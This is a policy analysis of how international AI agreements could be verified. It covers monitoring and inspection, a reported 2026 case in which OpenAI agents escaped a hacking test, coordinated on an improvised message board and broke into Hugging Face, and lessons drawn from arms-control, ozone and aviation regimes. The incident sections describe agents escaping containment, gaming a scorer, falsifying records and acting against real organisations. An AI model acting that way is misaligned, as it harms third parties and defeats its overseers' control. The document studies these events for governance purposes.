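Verification is stronger in mathematics than in engineering, biotechnology or defence. When an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems, its results included proofs that anyone could download and check by computer within minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. One reason for the gap is that nobody has defined what it means for a model to be safe in a hospital or an army as exactly as mathematicians state a theorem.

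States would be wiser to base an agreement on promises to stay below a compute limit, run specified tests and report the results than on a promise that models are safe. They can revise those promises as the science improves. Such an agreement would miss some dangers, but each state could find out whether the others were keeping it.

### How verification can widen access

Without good verification, states that wanted to pause training would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville) argues that better tools would let those data centres reopen. Hospitals and schools could then keep using existing models while training remained restricted. States would also agree more easily to a pause that required them to give up less.

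Verification could also make some chip exports acceptable. A government may refuse to sell advanced chips to a country because it fears that the buyer will pass them on. If the buyer agreed to register the chips and allow random checks, inspectors would need to look at only a sample. If 5 per cent of a large shipment were missing, checking 60 serial numbers chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third-party oversight as American AI spreads abroad. The consultancy tells readers to weigh its analysis in light of its interest in the subject.

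The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that trusted and confidential checks could help share AI's benefits. For example, a country might lend computing time to foreign scientists who are training a model to recognise crop diseases. It could check that the scientists stay within agreed limits without reading their data, such as farmers' records.

Verification can also directly benefit people who use AI. Anthropic notes that users cannot currently tell whether a service has secretly replaced the model they asked for with another, perhaps to save money. A clinic that chose a medical assistant for its good test results in Kinyarwanda could ask for proof that the same model was answering its questions. At present costs, it could afford to check only a small sample of the answers.

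Importing countries may resent checks that exporters don't accept at home. An exporter could answer that complaint better if it opened its own large data centres to the same inspectors, who would also gain experience at the sites where most frontier training takes place.

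## What fails when one function is missing

Before inspectors can verify a compute limit, others must choose a sensible limit, write it precisely and identify which sites to inspect. A rule that developers must test whether large models can help with biological weapons also depends on several groups. Researchers find out which tasks predict real danger and what score should cause concern. Standard-writers turn those findings into a protocol and a limit. Monitors then watch for warning signs, such as a large model with no test result or a score that jumps between versions, and give inspectors a short list of cases. Inspectors establish which warnings were right, with evidence that a rival government can accept. Researchers can then use the confirmed cases to see whether models that passed the test later caused trouble.

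That last step is easy to neglect because skipping it breaks no promise, but without it a committee can keep a poor test in force for years. The other dependencies vary in strength. For example, inspectors can do very little without written rules to check against, whereas researchers can do useful work without inspectors.

### A two-stage alarm

Suppose a company breaks an agreed limit in 5 per cent of the periods reviewed. Monitoring catches 80 per cent of these breaches and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the clean periods. Inspectors follow up every alarm. They confirm 90 per cent of the breaches that monitoring caught and wrongly confirm 2 per cent of the false alarms. The table shows the results for 1,000 periods.

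| Stage | Violations | Clean periods | Share that are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All periods | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Monitoring raises an alarm | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Inspectors confirm the alarm | 36 | 2 | 95% |

Alarms alone are wrong more than twice as often as they are right, but alarms that inspectors confirm are nearly always right. However, the inspectors fail to confirm four real violations, so the two stages together find 72 per cent of violations instead of 80. The accuracy of confirmed alarms also depends on how common violations are. If violations occurred in only 0.5 per cent of periods, about 64 per cent of confirmed alarms would be right.

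These figures assume that the two stages make independent errors, so that whatever causes a false alarm does not also mislead the inspectors. This assumption is doubtful if both stages rely on the company's logs. If a logging fault led inspectors to confirm 30 per cent of the false alarms instead of 2 per cent, only 56 per cent of confirmed alarms would be correct. A second check is most useful when it uses different evidence, such as power readings or another company's records.

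Punishing states on monitoring alarms alone, without inspections, would miss fewer violations but penalize honest states more often. In the earlier compliance example, a state lost 30 whenever others judged it guilty. An honest state would lose an average of 3 per period to false accusations if every alarm brought a penalty, compared with 0.06 if others waited for confirmation. An honest state that gained 2 per period from the agreement would therefore do better to leave it if every alarm were punished.

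### Removing one function at a time

The next table removes each function from the example in turn. The assumptions about weak research and a vague standard are illustrative.

| Missing function | What goes wrong | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The test measures the wrong thing, so dangerous conduct passes | If the rule covers only half of the dangerous conduct, another 50 dangerous periods break no rule, and inspectors confirm about 36 of 100 |
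| Standard-setting | The parties disagree about what they promised | If the accused can argue its way out of one confirmed case in three, only 24 of the 50 violations stand |
| Monitoring | Inspectors don't know where to look | If they check 135 periods at random, the same number as the alarms, they confirm about 6 of the 50 violations |
| Verification | Nobody can settle an accusation | The 40 real alarms stay mixed with 95 false ones |

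A lack of research is the hardest of these gaps to notice. The inspectors' reports are as accurate as before, and the official detection rate remains 72 per cent because the extra dangerous periods don't count as violations. Only an accident, or a study that compares test results with later harm, would reveal the fault.

Other countries gain little from a standard they cannot read. In August 2026, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not releasing it publicly. Without the text, foreign testers can't repeat the evaluations or judge whether an American result would satisfy their own rules.

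Random inspection without monitoring still finds about 12 per cent of violations, enough to deter cheating if the penalty were at least nine times the gain. Few international agreements carry penalties that large, so inspectors usually need a way to choose their targets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest recent test of this analysis began at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was evaluating how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Its agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined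 the attack.

The disclosed damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI (2026) later identified four accounts on other services that its agents had also entered during the incident.

The timeline below combines the two companies' accounts.

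| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team, which observed an agent doing this |
| 27 June | A security alert led to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's security responders, whose leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages |
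| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed testing, and agents rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | Apparently nobody responsible for stopping the test |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion but did not know which model was behind it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | The public and law enforcement, though nobody had identified the source |
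| 19–20 July | Another alert prompted an investigation at OpenAI, and the two companies compared evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | Everyone, including foreign governments |

OpenAI therefore had a warning two weeks before the break-in but did not connect its agents to the break-in until a week afterwards. The connection came partly from a match between the two companies' records. According to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them when it responded to the break-in.

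### What outsiders could confirm

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed the messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the agents' written reasoning. Their work corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, given on 21 July, that the models were after the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

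METR's investigation was narrow in scope. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its remedies would succeed. METR could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had locked away. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR said that every important redaction was mentioned. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* contrasts this brief review with a comprehensive investigation of root causes.

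METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. METR said this concern influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

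The assumption of independent errors also looks weak here. METR relied on records that OpenAI supplied, and at least 7 per cent of the agents' records contained entries that the agents had falsified as experiments. People could not read all the material, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that these agents had misled it, although it spotted no such deception and the falsified entries it found were small and obvious. Still, a government that treated OpenAI's and METR's reports as two independent confirmations would overestimate the evidence.

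A foreign government could be fairly confident that the break-in happened, because the attacker and the victim agreed about it and METR had examined the agents' reasoning. It could not confirm from the public accounts that OpenAI had found all the damage, that the dangerous model was secure, or that the new safeguards worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

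A foreign government also could not tell how common such events were. In September, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) described another episode, in which thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German programming site and posted more than 18,000 messages, and reported that the EU was investigating. The OECD generates these summaries with AI and does not present them as its official view, so they are useful as leads but poor as proof. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) mentions FBI involvement, so American authorities may know more, but nothing obliges them to share what they know with other countries.

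### The UN panel's reading of the incident

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, ten weeks after the break-in ended. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel had no inspectors of its own, so it could explain the existing evidence but not collect what was missing.

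The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said in the panel's press release that three conditions for losing control had all been met: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

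In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as mainly a technical problem with the models. They want more attention to corporate liability. The timeline supports their objection, since people at OpenAI saw warning signs in May, June and early July and the tests continued. But the panel named poor cybersecurity as the first lesson, and liability would not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for. The panel's concern about concealment also needs qualifying, because Greenblatt reports that the agents worked hard to fool the scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

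This disagreement affects which function governments build first. If the incident was mainly a training failure, shared research looks most urgent. If it was mainly negligence, a standard for dangerous tests, with penalties for ignoring it, would do more.

### What each function would have changed

A standard would probably have made the largest difference. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge for themselves whether agents misusing an internal service was serious enough to stop a test. A written rule could have required them to stop any hacking test whose agents crossed its boundary, and to get senior approval before restarting. Under a similar rule that OpenAI has since adopted for its most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). An international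 standard could extend this rule to other developers, though it would have had to exist before July to help Hugging Face.

Research could have removed part of the agents' motive. The hacking test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. If earlier studies had shown that agents given impossible tasks start attacking the systems around them, evaluators could have removed those tasks or rewarded agents for reporting that they were stuck. Researchers already knew that models cheat on tests, but they knew much less about what happens when a thousand models can cooperate.

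Outside monitoring would have helped only if it covered near misses. OpenAI reported the flaw in its internal software service to the manufacturer on 6 July, but other companies learned nothing from that report about how the agents had behaved. An incident system that received the June events could have warned other developers, and someone might have asked why OpenAI was restarting the test the next day. After the break-in, a shared channel could have helped Hugging Face identify the source sooner. That would not have undone the damage to Hugging Face, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, so even three days' notice would have been of some use.

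Verification would have done least to prevent the break-in. OpenAI had made no formal declaration about the test for a foreign inspector to check. If it had declared that the environment was isolated, a verifier could have tried to escape it, but might well have missed flaws that nobody yet knew about. Verification matters more for the aftermath, when an inspector with access to OpenAI's systems could tell other governments whether the company had secured the model and whether its new controls worked. METR's remit did not allow this.

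### What one company could have fixed alone

OpenAI could probably have prevented this break-in without any international body. It already had software that reads its models' written reasoning and flags misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its detection for the retrospective reviews, when it already knew what had happened. Even so, after the warnings of the previous weeks, a modest system might have been enough to prevent the break-in.

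OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. But some of those protections interfere with testing what the model can do at full strength, a conflict that passive monitoring avoids. Repairing individual flaws was not enough, because after OpenAI closed one route in early July, the agents found others within days of the restart.

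Security specialists mostly draw ordinary lessons. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating anything that runs code and watching login credentials closely. Saxe, an outside expert quoted by Scientific American, thought better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

The incident is weak evidence that preventing such a breach requires international governance. Most of what was missing was monitoring and rule-setting inside OpenAI, and an American regulator could have required both.

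The case for international governance rests on the problems that remain after one company makes its own repairs. During a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Pinsent Masons reports. AISI ended the tests after detecting the activity. The incident shows that a public body can make a related mistake, and that a government that runs its own tests gets evidence it would otherwise have to request from a company.

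The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Even if OpenAI improved its security, those other developers would not learn what had gone wrong. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The UN panel's broader reason for sharing is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

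### Whether all four are always needed

Governance does not always need all four functions. The July incident produced useful knowledge with only some of them in place. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, METR checked part of the account, and the UN panel related it to earlier research. None of this required a common international standard for such tests.

Some pairs of functions are useful without the other two. Research and monitoring can reveal new dangers, even if nobody has agreed what to do about them. Research and standards can give willing developers a better test, which is roughly what the measurement network's joint exercises aim to produce. A common form for incident reports combines standards with monitoring, so a warning from California can reach a hospital in Nairobi without an inspector visiting either place. Monitoring and verification can establish what happened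 in a single case, as METR partly did at OpenAI.

Standards and verification work well together for declared sites. Two governments could agree on a compute limit for ten named data centres and inspect all ten with little further monitoring, but they would learn nothing about an undeclared eleventh. Research and verification are the least useful pair for governments, who would have methods for checking compliance but no agreed rules to check. Customers can still benefit, for instance from proof that a service is running the model they paid for.

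All four functions become necessary when a state gives up something valuable because it trusts another state's promise, with a mutual limit on training as the main example. It follows from the compliance inequality that a serious weakness in one function can then make the others ineffective. The research does not always have to be new. Engineers already know how to count chips and estimate compute, but they know far less about which test scores predict danger.

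If governments waited until all four functions were in place, they would delay steps that could help now. Speakers at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September asked for measures that can mostly start separately, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing threats. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for systems to verify commitments and for narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The incident definition and reporting mechanism can start before the verification systems, which will take longer to negotiate.

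Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested the most demanding form of openness, in which companies might have to share full records of their agents' actions. These records would let many more researchers check a company's account, but they could also contain attack methods and trade secrets. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Sharing complete records with a few trusted institutes would be a more realistic start.

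Partial steps carry risks. A standard that nobody checks puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for compliance while others only claim it. Governments may also use a reporting scheme as a reason to put off harder commitments. They can limit these risks by adding functions in the right order. An incident system whose alarms are right only 30 per cent of the time can still show researchers and security teams where to look, but governments need a second check that draws on different evidence before they attach penalties to those alarms.

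## Evidence from biological, nuclear, ozone and aviation agreements

Several older agreements operated for decades with only some of the four functions, so their records can be used to test the argument. Proposals for AI often borrow from four of these agreements, which cover biological weapons, nuclear material, the ozone layer and civil aviation.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

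The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

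The lack of inspections also left a doubtful accusation unresolved. According to NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the United States accused the Soviet Union in 1981 of supplying mycotoxins, poisons that fungi produce. Independent scientists later found that samples of the supposed weapon, "yellow rain" from South-East Asia, consisted largely of bee droppings. For years, governments therefore had no agreed way to distinguish this probably mistaken suspicion from the accurate one.

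The Arms Control Association argues that demanding an inspection would have forced Moscow to bar the inspectors openly, and that the resulting attention might have limited its later build-up. This is plausible but far from certain, because Moscow had already withstood years of American accusations.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. The final session opened on 23 July 2001. On its third day, the United States rejected both the draft and further negotiations on such an agreement, according to the Acronym Institute (2001), a British disarmament group. Other governments knew that Washington disliked the text, but few had expected it to abandon the talks as well, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

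That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the attacks did not change the American position. On the afternoon of 7 December, the last day of the convention's review conference, the US delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference broke off, an outcome the Acronym Institute calls unprecedented.

The United States argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies and defence laboratories. NTI points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. A fermenter that grows a vaccine strain can also grow anthrax. Other governments thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between intrusive inspection and secrecy. Some wanted to adopt it without the United States. According to NTI, the chairman, Tibor Tóth, saw no sense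 in that because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

The convention still has no means of verifying compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Because the convention has lacked both verification and part of the research function, its failures don't show how much either gap matters on its own.

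### Nuclear safeguards: what inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was subject to international inspections, unlike the Soviet biological programme. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and under a safeguards agreement that took effect in 1972, the IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Most of this was fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited the agreed points about twice a year, counted the fuel and found it all there.

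Iraqi engineers were meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered the programme. One of its methods used large electromagnets to separate uranium, a technique from the 1940s that foreign analysts had considered obsolete.

The earlier inspections had confirmed that Iraq's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. The IAEA already had the legal right to request special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used that right to look for undeclared work and had little information about where to look. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can adopt on top of their existing agreements.

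| | Ordinary safeguards before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment |
| Where inspectors can go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and some places elsewhere |
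| Evidence | Accounts, seals, cameras and measurements of declared material | Also swabs from the additional places, which can reveal minute traces of enriched uranium |
| What the IAEA tries to establish | That nobody has diverted declared material | Also that there is no undeclared material or activity |

More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. But a state can decline to adopt one, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021.

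Better inspection also can't make other states respond well to the results. In 1992, analysis of samples showed that North Korea had given a false account of how much plutonium it had separated. When the IAEA demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. In early 2003, inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. They were right, but the United States and its allies invaded within weeks.

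Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted these inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. But belief in the danger can't be the whole explanation, because the United States rejected biological inspections in the same year as a deadly biological attack.

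### The ozone layer: rules that could change

The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required only a cut of about half in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and foaming gases that destroy ozone, but it included a way to tighten that limit. Expert panels review the science, the effects of ozone loss and the available technology. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes the major scientific assessments, published every four years, as direct input to the treaty process. The parties can then speed up the schedule for a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without a new round of ratification.

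In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them change. Every party reports its production and trade each year. The parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

#### The unexpected CFC-11

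CFC-11 was common in insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster as old foam leaked the last of its gas. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, by Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, reported this in 2018 and estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

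Montzka and colleagues concluded from the slowdown and two other observations that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, and autumn air carrying industrial pollution from East Asia to the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii had started to contain extra CFC-11. Old buildings could hardly have released so much gas so suddenly. Changes in the winds that carry CFC-11 high into the atmosphere, where sunlight destroys it, could have contributed to the slowdown. Simulations of those winds suggested that the true increase in emissions might be only half as large as it appeared, but they reproduced the wider gap between the hemispheres only when emissions rose.

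Measurements in Hawaii are taken too far from Asia to show where the CFC-11 came from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and traced the winds backwards. They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. By 2021 nobody had identified the source of the rest.

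Journalists and campaigners had by then reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, to 52,000 tonnes, roughly their level before the rise (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*). Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent, plus or minus 30 percentage points, of the fall from the 2014–2017 average.

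Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall, which came before the pandemic. The evidence is circumstantial. Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than atmospheric measurements implied. Measurements of related chemicals also suggest that production in eastern China was already declining in 2017–2018, so the publicity may have sped up a fall that had started without it.

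Air samples measure only the gas that leaks, which is much less than factories make. Unreported production probably averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. It added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the gas held in foam and equipment, which will leak it for decades. If the drop in emissions lasts, the extra damage to the ozone layer should still be small.

Official reports alone would have shown that countries were complying. Measurements from instruments that scientists had set up to study the atmosphere contradicted those reports, and collecting them didn't require anyone to enter a Chinese factory. But emissions had been rising for about five years before the first paper appeared.

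#### Gaps that remain

Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing. Two months later the parties discussed new monitoring stations, especially for the global South, but failed to agree on how host countries would run them. They also considered another mismatch between reports and measurements, this time for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. The Ozone Secretariat says they encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis.

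Another problem is the protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, which assumes that only about 0.5 per cent escapes. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects losses of 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century, which could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. Factories that comply with the exemption can still contribute to this delay, so preventing it would require changing the rule.

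### Aviation: audits and closed airspace

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created ICAO, the UN agency that writes detailed standards for aircraft, pilots, airports and air traffic control. For half a century ICAO largely trusted states to apply them. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the US aviation regulator began assessing whether foreign governments supervised their airlines properly. ICAO's own audits, which became mandatory in 1999, examine the national regulators that inspect the airlines.

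ICAO cannot punish states, but its audits can give foreign regulators a common reason to act. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Under the threat of losing routes, Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

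Flying has become far safer since the 1940s, though better engines, radar and navigation account for much of the improvement. Airlines also have their own strong reasons to prevent crashes, which kill their passengers and crews and drive customers away. The penalty also works unevenly, because the United States can restrict Thai airlines with little harm to itself, but Thailand could not do the same to American ones.

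### What else explains the outcomes

The four agreements differed in more than whether they had checks, so we can't conclude from these cases alone that checks explain why some agreements succeeded and others failed.

| Agreement | Scientific input | Checks | Consequence of a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No permanent body | None | A complaint to the Security Council | Large secret Soviet programme |
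| Nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991 | Well-established methods | Declared material only | A report to the Security Council | Secret programme missed |
| Ozone | Regular assessments | National reports, which air measurements can contradict | Possible loss of trade and funding | Nearly complete phase-out, with one large breach found late |
| Aviation | Accident investigations | National inspections, with international audits since 1999 | Loss of routes | Much safer flying |

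The two successes had workable penalties as well as better checks, so enforcement could explain the pattern about as well as verification does. Changes within a single case are better evidence because fewer other factors vary. In Iraq, inspectors with wider access found within months what routine visits had missed for years. The rule also stayed the same in the CFC-11 episode, when independent measurements revealed a breach that did not appear in the reports.

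Other features made the ozone problem easier to solve. A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of them. Industry found substitutes for most uses at a tolerable cost. Governments also had a strong reason to act, because ozone loss causes skin cancer everywhere. A US government analysis in the late 1980s found that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, and a treaty is easier to keep when its members would do much of what it requires anyway.

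These explanations largely account for general compliance, but they do less to explain the CFC-11 episode, in which some producers found the banned gas attractive despite the substitutes, and shared interest did not stop them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) covers a meeting of diplomats working with the treaty, whose progress depends on money, accessible alternatives and reliable monitoring together. In terms of the compliance inequality, substitutes reduce the gain from cheating, the threat of lost trade and funding raises its cost, and monitoring makes detection more likely. Because all of these were present, nobody can say how much each contributed.

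Similar doubts apply to weapons agreements. Most countries have never tried to build a nuclear bomb, often for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as the expense or an ally's protection. The US military had decided that it could manage without biological weapons, and the United States gave them up in 1969, before the convention existed and without waiting for anyone to inspect Soviet laboratories.

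### Cooperation with little formal verification

The 1963 test ban is the best-known counterexample. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but created no inspectorate. Each relied on its own or an ally's seismometers, satellites and aircraft that sampled the air for fallout. None of the three has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since, though they carried out hundreds of tests underground, which the treaty allowed.

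In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each used its own satellites to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what the agreements covered. They limited launchers partly because satellite images could show silos but not how many warheads were inside. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. Satellites could still reveal serious breaches, such as the large radar that the United States spotted near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the missile-defence treaty.

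In 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced within days of each other that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no agreed checks. Both wanted those weapons under tighter control as the Soviet Union broke up, so neither needed much assurance to go ahead. American officials later doubted that Russia had fully carried out its pledge, but they had no agreed way to check.

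These cases refute the claim that cooperation always needs an international inspectorate. They are weaker evidence against the claim that promises that require sacrifice need verification, because in 1963 and 1972 each superpower checked the other's compliance itself. Very few countries could do this, and it became less adequate when negotiators wanted to control weapons that satellites could not distinguish. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

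Formal verification does not guarantee that an agreement will last. The New START treaty limited American and Russian warheads and provided for regular on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Where AI fits

AI has a lot in common with biology. A thief can copy a stolen model, or grow more of a stolen bacterial culture, at almost no cost. The same tools serve medicine and weapons, and private companies have valuable secrets in the places inspectors would want to see. The failure of 2001 is therefore an uncomfortable precedent, especially as the United States again has the leading industry. But inspectors can count advanced AI chips, whose supply is controlled by a handful of firms. Biological weapons have no equivalent, since many firms make fermenters.

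Large training runs resemble nuclear work in that they need a scarce input and sites that are hard to hide. Much as with nuclear inspections in Iraq, a perfect check of declared data centres could miss a secret project in the next building, so inspectors would need the right to look there too. The comparison weakens once training ends, because a finished model can be carried off the site on a storage device and run on other chips, whereas a bomb still needs its uranium. Chips also have far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium, so a strict limit on them would harm the public more.

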